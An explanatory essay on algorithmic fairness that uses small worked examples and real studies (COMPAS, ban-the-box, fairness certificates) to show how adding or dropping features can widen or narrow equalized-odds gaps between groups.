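A lender who sees only feature 1 can accept everyone, no one, the people with a 1, or the people with a 0. In both groups, A and D, feature 1 is 1 for half of the qualified people and half of the unqualified people. Accepting the people with a 1 therefore gives a TPR and an FPR of ½ in both groups, and so does accepting the people with a 0. All four classifiers have a gap of zero. The same is true of feature 2a, so each feature alone has a worst-case gap of zero.

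But a lender who sees both features can compare them. The two values are always equal in group A and always different in group D. If the lender accepts everyone whose values match, it accepts all of A and rejects all of D. The TPR and FPR are then both 1 for A and 0 for D, so the gap is 1, the largest possible.

(Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, a later version of the paper, go through this example twice. The second time, the lender accepts x1, x3, x5 and x7, which gives a gap of zero. This must be a slip, because those are just the people with a 1 on feature 1.)

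Of the 16 classifiers on these two features, six have a gap of 0, eight have a gap of ½ and two have a gap of 1. All 16 make exactly four errors, because every cell contains one qualified and one unqualified person. The features are useless for predicting who is qualified, and a lender can learn only an applicant's group from them. A limit on errors wouldn't stop a malicious lender from choosing a classifier with a gap of 1, since it makes no more errors than rejecting everybody.

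An exact pattern like this is contrived, but features that jointly reveal group membership are common. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite Bertrand and Kamenica's finding that people's gender can be classified almost perfectly from consumption data alone.

### Two useless features that predict perfectly

Feature 2b now replaces feature 2a. On its own, 2b looks the same as 2a, because it too is 1 for half of each of the four kinds of people. A lender who sees only feature 1 or only feature 2b gets four of the eight applicants wrong under any decision rule. No classifier that uses just one of these features can therefore meet an error limit below 50%, so a fairness-driven lender has none to choose from.

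With both features, the lender can again compare each applicant's two values, and this time they match for every qualified applicant and no one else. If the lender accepts the applicants whose values match, it makes no errors, so the gap is zero.

The worst-case gap is also zero here. Each cell contains one person from A and one from D with the same outcome, so any decision about a cell affects both groups equally. A malicious lender could reject every qualified applicant and accept every unqualified one, but it couldn't make its error rates differ between the groups.

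Lechner and colleagues state the result using a weighted loss that counts each error as ½ when both kinds of error matter equally. They claim that neither feature alone allows a loss below ½. That is true of the ordinary error rate, but their loss is half that rate, so four errors in eight give a loss of ¼. The 2022 version uses the ordinary error rate but drops the fairness-driven lender, and this example with it.

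Features 2a and 2b have identical statistics when considered individually, but one makes feature 1 dangerous and the other makes it useful. A regulator who approved features one by one, checking each against group and outcome, could not tell 2a and 2b apart.

### What an extra feature can do

Adding a feature never lowers the worst-case gap or raises the best-case gap. A lender can ignore the extra feature, so every classifier that was available before is still available. The worst-case gap is the maximum over all available classifiers, and the best-case gap is the minimum over those that meet the error limit. Having more classifiers to choose from can't lower that maximum or raise that minimum.

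The eight people show both effects:

| Feature set | Worst-case gap | Lowest error rate | Smallest gap at that error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2a | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2b | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Features 1, 2a and 2b | 1 | 0% | 0 |

With all three features, every person has a different combination of values, so the lender can decide about each person separately. This allows both perfect decisions and complete discrimination.

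How much a feature changes the two numbers depends entirely on the other features. It changes nothing if they already determine its value. Feature 2a, on the other hand, raises the worst-case gap from 0 to 1 when the lender already has feature 1. (For the accuracy-driven lender, an extra feature can move the gap in either direction.)

Random draws don help a malicious lender widen the gap. A randomized classifier's TPRs and FPRs are weighted averages of those of the deterministic classifiers it mixes, so its gap can't exceed the largest gap among them. Random draws can help a fairness-driven lender narrow the gap, though, as the correction of credit scores showed.

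A malicious lender who has to stay in business must also limit errors. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) develops a method that computes the smallest and largest disparity among models whose loss stays within a limit. Suppose the lender sees only the original classifier's label and the group for each of the 200 applicants. Accepting everyone in A and rejecting everyone in D produces a gap of 1 and 70 errors. If the lender may make at most 52 errors, only two deterministic classifiers remain. One is the original, with a gap of 0.15. The other keeps the original decisions for A and rejects everyone in D, with 40 errors and a gap of 0.5.

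### When the worst-case gap is zero

Feature 1 has a worst-case gap of zero because its values are distributed the same way in both groups, among the qualified and among the unqualified. In general, the worst-case gap is zero exactly when the features are independent of the group given the outcome. This means that each cell must contain equal shares of A's and D's qualified people, and equal shares of their unqualified people.

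To prove this, suppose first that the shares match in every cell. Then whichever cells a lender accepts, their shares add up to the same TPR and the same FPR in both groups. If the shares differ in some cell, a lender can accept only the people in that cell, and the TPRs or the FPRs will differ.

Lechner and Ben-David call this property "zero-group-knowledge" because someone who already knows a person's outcome learns nothing about their group from the features. They credit earlier work with the first half of the proof and add the second. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove the first half again for the internal representations of neural networks, such as those that read chest X-rays.

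The financial record in the previous section meets this condition, so a lender who sees only the record has a worst-case gap of zero. If the lender also sees the applicant's language, the worst-case gap rises to 1.

The condition depends only on how each group's qualified people and, separately, its unqualified people are spread over the cells, not on base rates. Parikh and colleagues use this to show that the property survives a change in base rates. Their example is a new contraceptive pill that makes a disease more common among women but not among men. If sick women still look the same on file as sick men, and healthy women the same as healthy men, equalized odds still holds for every classifier. The best case may not survive the change, because the error rate depends on how many people are sick.

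The condition is hard to meet, though. Suppose that among patients with a disease, men tend to have more severe cases, and the file includes severity. Severity then differs by sex among people with the same outcome, so the worst-case gap is above zero. Parikh and colleagues point out that to remove the gap, someone would have to record different severities as the same, depending on the patient's sex. A doctor using the altered file could no longer tell how sick a given patient was.

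### The exact worst-case gap

When the condition fails, we can find the largest possible gap with four cells by trying every classifier. With 40 cells there are about a trillion classifiers, too many to try, so we use a formula instead.

For each cell, let

d₁ = (share of A's qualified people in the cell) − (share of D's qualified people in the cell),

d₀ = (share of A's unqualified people in the cell) − (share of D's unqualified people in the cell).

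If a lender accepts some set of cells, the difference in TPRs is the sum of d₁ over those cells and the difference in FPRs is the sum of d₀. The half-sum gap is half the total of their absolute values. For any two numbers a and b, |a| + |b| equals the larger of |a + b| and |a − b|. So

gap = ½ × the larger of |sum of (d₁ + d₀)| and |sum of (d₁ − d₀)|, with both sums over the accepted cells.

This form is easier to maximize, because each expression is the absolute value of a single sum. Take d₁ + d₀ first. Over *all* cells it adds up to zero, since each group's shares add up to 1. The positive values therefore cancel the negative ones exactly. The lender gets the largest sum by accepting every cell where d₁ + d₀ is positive and no others, and that sum is half the total of the absolute values. The same goes for d₁ − d₀. The result is

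worst-case gap = ¼ × the larger of Σ|d₁ + d₀| and Σ|d₁ − d₀|, with both sums over all cells.

The formula takes the larger of the two sums, which correspond to two ways of discriminating. Accepting the cells where d₁ + d₀ is positive favors A among both qualified and unqualified people, so the lender is more lenient toward A. Accepting the cells where d₁ − d₀ is positive favors A's qualified people and D's unqualified people, so the lender makes better decisions about A than about D.

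| Feature set | Sum for leniency | Sum for accuracy | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2a | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Features 1 and 2b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The original label of the 200 applicants | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the accepted cell has d₁ = 0.2 and d₀ = −0.1, and the rejected cell has the opposite values. The worst-case gap equals the original classifier's because the label alone allows only that classifier, its reverse and the two constant classifiers.

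The formula also shows why an extra feature never lowers the worst-case gap. The feature splits some cells in two, and the absolute values of the two parts add up to at least the absolute value of the whole. The sum is larger only if the parts have opposite signs, one leaning toward A and the other toward D.

With a continuous feature the sums become integrals, but the argument is the same. Consider the lender from the previous section who knows only the applicant's income, which tends to be higher in A. The accurate rule was to accept everyone above 0, with a gap of 0.477. This is also the most damaging rule of the lenient kind. But the lender could do worse by accepting people with incomes above 1.34 *or below −1.34* and rejecting everyone in between:

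| Accept | TPR, A | TPR, D | FPR, A | FPR, D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes above 0 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.477 |
| Incomes above 1.34 or below −1.34 | 0.744 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.744 | 0.566 |

High earners are mostly people from A who would repay, and low earners are mostly people from D who wouldn't. Accepting both groups therefore serves A well but lends to the wrong people in D. No bank would do this for profit, but a malicious lender might. The largest gap a lender can reach using income alone is 0.566, while a lender with the language and the financial record can reach a gap of 1. The optimal scores in the two situations have identical statistics, but the worst-case gaps differ because they depend on the features a lender holds and not only on the score.

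### Bounds that can be twice too high

Lechner and Ben-David don't give an exact value, but they prove an upper and a lower bound. Both use the distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the shares that any one set of cells contains. For the qualified people in A and D this distance is ½Σ|d₁|, and for the unqualified people it is ½Σ|d₀|. Their bounds are

worst-case gap ≤ ½ × (distance among the qualified) + ½ × (distance among the unqualified),

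worst-case gap ≥ ½ × (either distance).

They note that for some populations each bound is exact. For features 1 and 2a, both distances are 1, so the upper bound is 1, which is correct. But the same distances can go with a smaller worst-case gap. Rearrange the eight people so that each cell again contains one qualified and one unqualified person:

| Cell | Qualified person from | Unqualified person from | d₁ | d₀ | d₁ + d₀ | d₁ − d₀ |
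|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | D | ½ | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | D | A | −½ | ½ | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | D | D | −½ | −½ | −1 | 0 |

Both distances and the upper bound are still 1. But the absolute values in each of the last two columns add up to 2, so the worst-case gap is ½.

The upper bound is too high because it lets the lender choose one set of cells for qualified people and a different set for unqualified people. To make the TPRs differ as much as possible, the lender would accept cells 1 and 2. To do the same for the FPRs, it would accept cells 1 and 3 (or the reverse, 2 and 4). Doing both at once would require knowing who is qualified, which is what the lender uses the features to predict. With features 1 and 2a there was no conflict, since accepting the same two cells maximized both differences.

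Madras and colleagues had proved a similar bound in 2018. They train an adversary, a second model that tries to guess the group from the features, and show that the score of the best possible adversary limits the gap of every classifier. For equalized odds, they also give the adversary each person's outcome. This gives it the same unrealistic advantage, so its score can overstate the gap that a lender without the outcomes could produce.

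The upper bound is never more than twice the true value, because if the larger of the two distances is M, the lower bound is M/2 and the upper bound is at most M.

If the gap is instead measured as the *maximum* of the two differences, its worst value is the larger distance, because a lender can maximize one difference and ignore the other. In the rearranged example, the worst maximum gap is 1, which the lender reaches by accepting cells 1 and 2. The FPRs are then both ½, and the half-sum gap is only ½. A regulator would therefore judge this feature set quite differently depending on which measure the report used.

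### Estimating it from a sample

The formula requires knowing how the whole population is spread over the cells. When it is estimated from a sample, the worst-case gap tends to come out too high, as a single classifier's gap does, and the problem is worse here because every cell adds its own error. If a feature has ten equally common values and no connection to group or outcome, its true worst-case gap is zero, but the estimate from a sample of 200 applicants would average about 0.2.

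If every applicant's file is unique, each cell contains one person, and the formula gives a worst-case gap of 1 whatever the features are. Real files with dozens of features are normally like this. A lender with those files could pick out the 100 people in A one by one, so the result isn't entirely an artifact. But it is weak evidence of how well the features would identify the group among new applicants.

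Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid the problem by limiting the number of cells. They train a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features, and replace each person's file with the leaf where that person ends up, which is all the lender sees. Because many people share a leaf, they can count how many come from each group and put a confidence interval around the proportion. They combine the intervals into a certificate, a number that, with 95% confidence, exceeds the disparity of every possible classifier on the leaves.

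They tested a certificate for demographic parity on health insurance records, with patients over and under 60 as the groups. An ordinary neural network trained on the leaves had a difference in acceptance rates of 0.262, and the certificate was 0.391. They then trained 24 more classifiers of various kinds, half to predict the outcome and half to be as unfair as possible. The difference was below the certificate for all 24. Some of the classifiers trained for accuracy were less fair than the neural network, so testing only one kind of model would have understated the risk even without a malicious lender.

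More leaves meant a higher certificate. In the setting tuned for accuracy, increasing the maximum number of leaves from 3 to 50 raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2% and the certificate from 0.138 to 0.303. The certificate rises because a finer division gives a malicious lender more options, and because each leaf contains fewer people, which widens the intervals. The ordinary classifier's disparity fell slightly over the same range, from 0.081 to 0.058, so it did not show that the worst case might be getting worse.

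Jovanović and colleagues use the half-sum gap for equalized odds. They compute one certificate for people with outcome 1 and another for people with outcome 0, then average the two. This average is Lechner and Ben-David's upper bound with a margin for sampling error, so it can be twice as high as it needs to be even with unlimited data. They report that their certificates become loose at high accuracy, much more so for equalized odds. Bounding the two sums in the exact formula instead might tighten them.

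The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the limit and the confidence level in advance. It transforms the data with a neural network, trains an adversary to guess the group from the transformed data, and tests on separate data whether the adversary's disparity is safely below the limit. If it isn't, the method returns "No Solution Found". The paper extends the method to the maximum gap by running the test once for each outcome. This doesn't loosen the bound, because the worst maximum gap equals the larger of the two outcomes' worst gaps.

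The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary. With a few dozen leaves, finding that adversary only takes counting, but with a neural network's continuous output, nobody can be sure that a trained adversary is the best one. Jovanović and colleagues cite several studies in which methods that relied on trained adversaries made their data look considerably fairer than they were. Luo and colleagues consider their separately trained adversary more reliable than one trained together with the representation. That seems right, but a weak adversary would still produce a limit that is too low.

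### When the group itself is a feature

If the feature set includes the group, the worst-case gap is 1, the largest possible, because a lender can accept all of A and reject all of D.

But the correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed also needs to know each applicant's group. Suppose a lender has only the original label of each of the 200 applicants and may make at most 67 errors. Without the group, the lender has to apply the same acceptance probabilities to both groups. The gap is then 0.15 times the difference between the probabilities of accepting someone with a "yes" and someone with a "no". It is zero only if the two probabilities are equal, which means ignoring the label and making at least 70 errors. If the lender also knows the group, the correction reaches a gap of exactly zero with 67 errors on average.

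Without the correction's random draws, the smallest gap a lender can reach with at most 67 errors is still 0.15, even if the lender knows each applicant's group. Tang and Zhang require, among other conditions for deterministic classifiers, that each decision go to some members of every group, which rules out any lender who accepts people only from group A.

So the same feature raises the worst-case gap to its maximum and lowers the best-case gap to zero. Withholding applicants' group from lenders protects applicants only if the other features don't reveal it, and it prevents a lender who wants to be fair from making the correction. Giving lenders the group allows the correction but leaves malicious lenders free to discriminate, so someone has to check the actual decisions, and the eight counts are enough for that check.

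Liang and colleagues analyze this choice for a policymaker who controls a hospital's data but not its algorithm. They measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' overall error rates, so their results don't carry over directly to equalized odds. If the policymaker also chose the algorithm, access to group identity could never hurt, because the policymaker could always choose an algorithm that ignores it. Access can sometimes hurt when the hospital chooses the algorithm and cares only about accuracy.

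They find that the answer depends on whether the other inputs are "group-balanced", meaning that each group's best algorithm makes fewer errors in that group than in the other. If they are, banning group identity as an input makes things worse for every policymaker who prefers lower and more equal error rates. Otherwise, a ban can be the right choice for some of these policymakers. An input might fail this test if it is more accurate for one group, as when medical records are more complete for rich patients than for poor ones.

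The policymaker in their model can also blur an input instead of banning it, for instance by adding noise or merging categories. Under weak conditions, the right blurring leads an accuracy-driven hospital to the same error rates the policymaker would have chosen with full control of the algorithm. This works because the hospital will predictably make the most accurate use of the data it receives. A malicious hospital wouldn't, so the policymaker would have to blur the data until no classifier could produce a large gap.

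## Twelve people: the same feature can widen or narrow the gap

When a lender aims for accuracy, an extra feature can widen or narrow the gap. Lechner and colleagues prove that the direction can depend on what else the lender knows. This can happen even when the feature alone reveals nothing about an applicant's group or qualifications.

### What the most accurate classifier does

A lender has to treat everyone in a cell alike. Accepting a cell causes one error for each unqualified person in it, and rejecting it causes one error for each qualified person. The most accurate classifier therefore accepts a cell if more than half of its people are qualified and rejects it if fewer than half are. If exactly half are qualified, the cell is tied and both decisions are equally accurate.

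The **accuracy-driven gap** is the largest gap among the most accurate classifiers on a feature set. Suppose the lender in the running example sees only the original label of each of the 200 applicants. Of the 86 labeled "accept", 52 are qualified, and of the 114 labeled "reject", 18 are. The lender therefore makes the fewest errors by keeping both labels, which gives an accuracy-driven gap of 0.15. If the lender also knows each applicant's group, it makes the fewest errors by rejecting everyone in D, and the gap rises to 0.5.

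Ties can make a big difference to the accuracy-driven gap. With features 1 and 2a from the previous section, every cell is tied, so all 16 classifiers are equally accurate and the gap is 1. A lender could choose a classifier with that gap without intending to discriminate.

Lechner and Ben-David overlook this in their test for a zero accuracy-driven gap. The test merges all cells that have the same share of qualified people, then checks that each merged cell contains equal shares of A's and D's qualified people, and equal shares of their unqualified people. Features 1 and 2a pass, because merging their cells puts all eight people into one cell. Passing does guarantee a zero gap if the lender makes the same decision about all tied cells.

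### The theorem and its two conditions

The theorem applies to any feature that meets two conditions:

- At least two of its values each occur among the qualified and the unqualified people of both groups. Neither of these values settles which group someone belongs to or whether they are qualified.
- Nobody is identifiable from the feature's value, the group and the outcome together. Any combination of the three that occurs at all belongs to at least two people.

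For every such feature, there is a population in which adding the feature to one set of features raises the accuracy-driven gap and adding it to another set lowers it. Only the lender's other information differs between the two cases.

The conditions restrict only which combinations occur, not how often, so the proof can use a population in which everyone with one particular value of the feature is an unqualified member of A. Such a feature is very informative, so the proof alone doesn't show that an uninformative feature can have opposite effects, but an example with twelve people does.

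### Twelve applicants and a driver's license

Half of the twelve applicants are qualified, and half are from each group. The feature in question is whether someone has a driver's license:

| | License | No license |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | x1 | x2, x3 |
| Qualified, group D | x5 | x4, x6 |
| Unqualified, group A | x8 | x7, x9 |
| Unqualified, group D | x12 | x10, x11 |

One person in three has a license in every row, so the license by itself says nothing about group or outcome. (Strictly, the example breaks the second condition, because each row has only one license holder. Counting everyone twice fixes this without changing any of the rates below.)

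Suppose the lender already knows which of three schools each applicant attended:

- North: x1, x4, x7, x10
- Central: x2, x5, x8, x11
- South: x3, x6, x9, x12

Each school has one person from each row of the table, so the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups whichever schools the lender accepts, and the gap is 0. But the lender always makes six errors, as many as if it rejected everyone.

Now the lender learns who has a license:

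| Cell | People | Most accurate decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, license | x1 | Accept | None |
| North, no license | x4, x7, x10 | Reject | x4 |
| Central, license | x5, x8 | Tied | x8 if accepted, x5 if rejected |
| Central, no license | x2, x11 | Tied | x11 if accepted, x2 if rejected |
| South, license | x12 | Reject | None |
| South, no license | x3, x6, x9 | Accept | x9 |

The number of errors falls from six to four. With two tied cells, there are four equally accurate classifiers, and all of them have the same gap:

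| Central, license | Central, no license | TPR, A | TPR, D | FPR, A | FPR, D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Accept | Reject | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Reject | Accept | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Reject | Reject | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

In the top row, for example, the gap is ½ × (1 − 2/3) + ½ × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/3.

How the lender breaks the ties doesn't matter, because the error in each tied cell favors the same group either way. In the cell with x5 and x8, the lender either accepts an unqualified person from A or rejects a qualified person from D, and both errors favor A. In the cell with x2 and x11, either error favors D. The lender also rejects x4, who is qualified and from D, and accepts x9, who is unqualified and from A, and both of these errors favor A. Three errors therefore favor A and one favors D, and each changes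 a rate by 1/3. The TPR and FPR differences always add up to 2/3 in A's favor, and half of that is 1/3.

A lender who wanted to remove this gap without knowing anyone's group would have to give up all the accuracy it gained from using the license. It could reach a gap of 1/6 with five errors, for example by also rejecting x1, but a gap of 0 requires six errors.

### The same license beside a different feature

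Suppose instead that the lender knows each applicant's job and not their school:

| Job | People | Decision without the license | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | x1, x5 | Accept | None |
| Baker | x2, x3, x12 | Accept | x12 |
| Nurse | x4, x6 | Accept | None |
| Miner | x7, x8, x9, x10, x11 | Reject | None |

There are no ties. The lender accepts all six qualified people, so the TPR is 1 in both groups. The only unqualified person it accepts is x12, one of three in D, so the FPR is 1/3 in D and 0 in A. The gap is ½ × 0 + ½ × (1/3 − 0) = 1/6.

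Among the bakers, x12 has a license and x2 and x3 don't. If the lender learns this, it can reject x12 and approve the other two. The license also separates x8 from the other miners, but no miner is qualified, so the lender still rejects them all. It now makes no errors, so the gap is 0.

(The job feature replaces a feature set printed in the 2021 and 2022 papers, whose listed cells give a rise from 0 to 1/6 and not the stated fall.)

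So adding the license raises the gap from 0 to 1/3 when the classifier already uses school, but lowers it from 1/6 to 0 when the classifier already uses job. Decisions become more accurate in both cases. The worst-case gap, which an extra feature can never lower, rises from 0 to 2/3 with school and stays at 1/2 with job.

The effect of a feature can also reverse for a single lender, depending on the order in which it collects the data. Suppose the lender starts with school and later adds both job and license. Adding license first raises the gap from 0 to 1/3, and adding job then lowers it to 0. Adding job first raises the gap from 0 to 1/6, and adding license then lowers it to 0.

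The size of these changes depends on what each kind of error costs. The lender in the credit study would accept a cell only if more than 82% of its people were qualified. For that lender, the license raises the gap from 0 to 1/6 beside school and lowers it from 1/3 to 0 beside job. The direction is the same as before in both cases, but the sizes are different. (Lechner and colleagues give the cut-off for unequal costs as the weight on rejecting a qualified person. It should be one minus that weight. The theorem isn't affected, because it assumes equal costs and both formulas then give ½.)

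### How removing an error can widen the gap

A gap can also widen when the lender's decisions were already good. In the school example, they were worthless before the lender learned about the license. If the lender instead knows everyone's job, and x7 is a nurse rather than a miner, the nurses are x4, x6 and x7. Two of the three are qualified, so the lender accepts them all.

| | Errors | FPR, A | FPR, D | Gap |
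|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | x7 and x12 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Job and license | x7 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

The license again corrects the error on x12. Previously that was the only error, so correcting it closed the gap. Now an error in A balances it, so correcting only the error on x12 opens a gap.

The general proof works the same way. It starts with a feature set that produces errors in both groups, then adds a feature that removes errors only in the group with the lower error rate, which widens the gap. The same feature narrows the gap when the errors it removes have no counterpart in the other group.

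In the example with x7, the license hurts only x12, who loses a loan that the lender never meant to give. A's rates don't change. Keeping the license from the lender would restore the gap of 0 only by bringing back the mistaken loan to x12.

A common recommendation, made by Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, is to measure more variables instead of constraining the model when the available features predict less well for one group. They suggest looking for clusters of people in which the groups' error rates differ most, and finding out what distinguishes those people. With the original jobs, this would lead the lender to the bakers, and the license would solve the problem. With x7 as a nurse, it would lead to the bakers and the nurses, and a lender who fixed only one of the two clusters would create a gap that wasn't there before. Measuring more variables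 will eventually close the gap if prediction becomes nearly perfect, but the gap may grow before then.

### Scoring features one at a time

Lechner and Ben-David conclude that the fairness of a single feature is an "ill defined notion". That seems right if "fair" means that using the feature narrows the gap. A regulator can't approve or ban the license on that basis, because whether it narrows the gap depends on whether the lender knows applicants' schools or their jobs.

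Several methods nevertheless give each feature a score. One is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible sets of the other features. For a lender who could use school, job and license, the license's average effect on the accuracy-driven gap is −1/36. This is close to zero even though adding the license raises the gap by 1/3 for one set and lowers it by 1/6 for two others. The average would also change if the lender had a different list of features.

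*Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) applies the Shapley value to a measure of discrimination that never falls when a feature is added. No feature can therefore get a negative score, so the scores can't show that a feature narrows the gap. Even a feature that widens the gap can score zero, because the measure is a product of three terms, one of which can't exceed the information that group and outcome share. That information is zero when the base rates are equal, as they are among the twelve applicants, so every feature here would score zero.

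*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) divides the unfairness of one trained model among its features. A feature's score can be negative, so the scores can show one feature offsetting another. But the scores describe how that model uses its features. A lender who drops a feature will normally train a new model, which may use the remaining features differently.

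To decide whether a particular lender should drop a feature, it makes more sense to remove it, refit the model and measure the gap again. Atif and Giudici (2026) take this approach with mortgage data in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, although they compare how prediction errors are distributed between groups and don't use equalized odds. The result of such a test applies only to dropping that one feature from a model with that lender's other features, so a lender considering dropping two has to test them together.

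Some objections to a feature don't depend on context. Someone might oppose using an applicant's medical history because it is private, or the language spoken at home because it has nothing to do with repayment. These objections are about what a lender should be allowed to consider, not how the feature will affect the gap.

The theorem also doesn't show how often a feature's effect reverses in practice. Whoever proves it can choose the population and both feature sets, and twelve invented applicants can't show whether reversals are common. A feature could still narrow the gap when added to nearly every feature set that real lenders use. Finding out requires real data, where extra features at least don't always affect fairness in the same direction. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) found that giving a language model more features didn't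 reliably make its predictions fairer and sometimes increased the disparities.

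## Dropping features from real data: recidivism, hiring and public surveys

For the twelve invented applicants, knowing who had a driver's license could widen or narrow the gap, depending on what else the lender knew. Studies of real data have also found that the effect of dropping or adding a feature varies. In the best-known comparison, from 2018, a model with only two features had about the same gap on the COMPAS data as the commercial score.

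### Two features instead of 137

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) trained two logistic regressions on ProPublica's Broward County data to predict who would be arrested again within two years. Logistic regressions are simple models that add up weighted features. Neither model used race. One used seven features: age, sex, the type and severity of the charge, adult convictions, and juvenile felonies and misdemeanors. The other used only age and the number of previous convictions.

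| | COMPAS | Seven features | Two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| FPR, Black defendants | 0.448 | 0.429 | 0.456 |
| FPR, white defendants | 0.235 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| FNR, Black defendants | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| FNR, white defendants | 0.477 | 0.473 | 0.461 |
| Half-sum gap | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Dropping five of the seven features cost no accuracy and didn't narrow the gap. (The three gaps are too close to rank, since the interval for COMPAS alone runs from 0.18 to 0.23.)

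In Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018), Dressel attributes the gap to criminal records. Black people in the US are more likely to have prior crimes on record, so a model that uses priors classifies more of them as risky, and "mathematically" their FPR is higher. This follows only if records also differ by race among people who weren't rearrested, because the FPR covers only those people. If records differed only because rearrest rates did, the FPRs would match at any cut-off, as they do for the financial record in Hardt and colleagues' first scenario. In Broward County the FPRs don't match, so age, priors or both must differ by race among people with the same outcome.

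The number 137 is misleading. Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items are "needs factors" and don't count toward the risk score. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, likewise write in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the changeable risk factors COMPAS records contribute to the score. So nobody showed that 135 predictors could be dropped without consequence. The comparison between seven features and two doesn't have this problem, because both models use the same method and the same data.

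Dressel and Farid also paid people online to predict rearrest from short descriptions of the defendants. The descriptions left out race, but according to O'Malley's notes on a talk by Dressel, people still predicted too much reoffending for Black defendants and too little for white ones. Telling a second set of participants each defendant's race did not significantly change accuracy or fairness.

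### Adding the neighborhood

Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, added features instead of dropping them. Using risk scores and pretrial cases from Broward County between 2013 and 2016, she found that adding data on defendants' neighborhoods barely improved prediction but substantially widened the differences in false positive rates by race and by economic status. A court could therefore drop these data while losing almost no accuracy.

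Even the small improvement may not be real, because it is measured on arrests rather than crimes. Suppose that 40% of defendants from the south of a county commit a new crime, compared with 30% of those from the north, but police arrest 30% of the offenders in the south and 60% in the north. The arrest rates are then 12% and 18%. A model trained on arrests will rate northern defendants as riskier, although they are less likely to commit a new crime. Without the neighborhood, the model gives everyone the same score, which predicts arrests less well but crimes better.

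*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* derives a general rule from cases like this. Developers should leave out a feature if, given the other features in the model, its relationship with the recorded outcome has the opposite sign to its relationship with the true outcome. The paper illustrates the rule by comparing simple and complex models trained on rearrests, using data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. It simulates the true outcomes because nobody observes who reoffended. Developers applying the rule can't observe true outcomes either, so they need outside evidence, such as data on where police patrol.

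### Asking people which features are fair

In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues started by surveying people online about the features in ProPublica's data and in records of police stops in New York. For each feature, they asked whether it is fair to use, whether using it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether using it would be fair if it increased the disparity between groups.

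They then scored each feature set by the share of respondents who considered every feature in it fair, and searched for the most accurate set at each level of approval. Restricting the model to features with high approval did little to reduce the fairness of its outcomes, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

A survey can settle the first question, since it concerns what courts ought to consider. The third is harder to apply because whether a feature increases the disparity depends on the other features, as the theorem in the previous section shows. If a respondent would accept the use of a defendant's age only if it didn't increase the disparity, that answer alone doesn't determine whether a particular court may use it.

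### Ban the box

Laws sometimes require employers to drop a feature. "Ban the box" rules, which many American states and cities have adopted, stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, though employers can usually check later. Supporters hoped the rules would help people with records and reduce racial disparities in employment. Critics worried that employers who couldn't see an applicant's record would guess it from race.

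Doleac and Hansen, in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), compared places that adopted the rules at different times and estimated that the rules lowered the employment rate of young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the rules took effect. At companies that had used the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the companies removed it and 43% more afterward.

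A later correction weakened the employment estimate but doesn't affect the callback experiment. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser fixed errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The estimates from one national survey hardly changed, but those from a second, much larger survey no longer showed a detectable effect. The larger survey should be better at detecting an effect of that size, so it is now doubtful that the rules reduced Black men's employment overall.

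These studies count callbacks and jobs, which correspond to acceptance rates. They don't measure equalized odds, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. But the critics' argument can also be applied to error rates. Suppose an employer hires anyone with more than a 68% chance of being suitable, and that 75% of applicants without a record are suitable, compared with 50% of those with one. Groups A and D each have 100 applicants, and 20 applicants in A and 40 in D have a record.

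| | TPR, A | TPR, D | FPR, A | FPR, D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer sees records | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Employer sees only the group | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An employer who sees the records hires everyone without a record. If the form omits them, the employer knows only each group's average chance of being suitable, 70% for A and 65% for D, so hires all of A and nobody from D. This assumes the employer is willing to break the law by using race. If the employer ignored race as well, everyone would have the same 67.5% chance of being suitable, so nobody would be hired and the gap would be zero.

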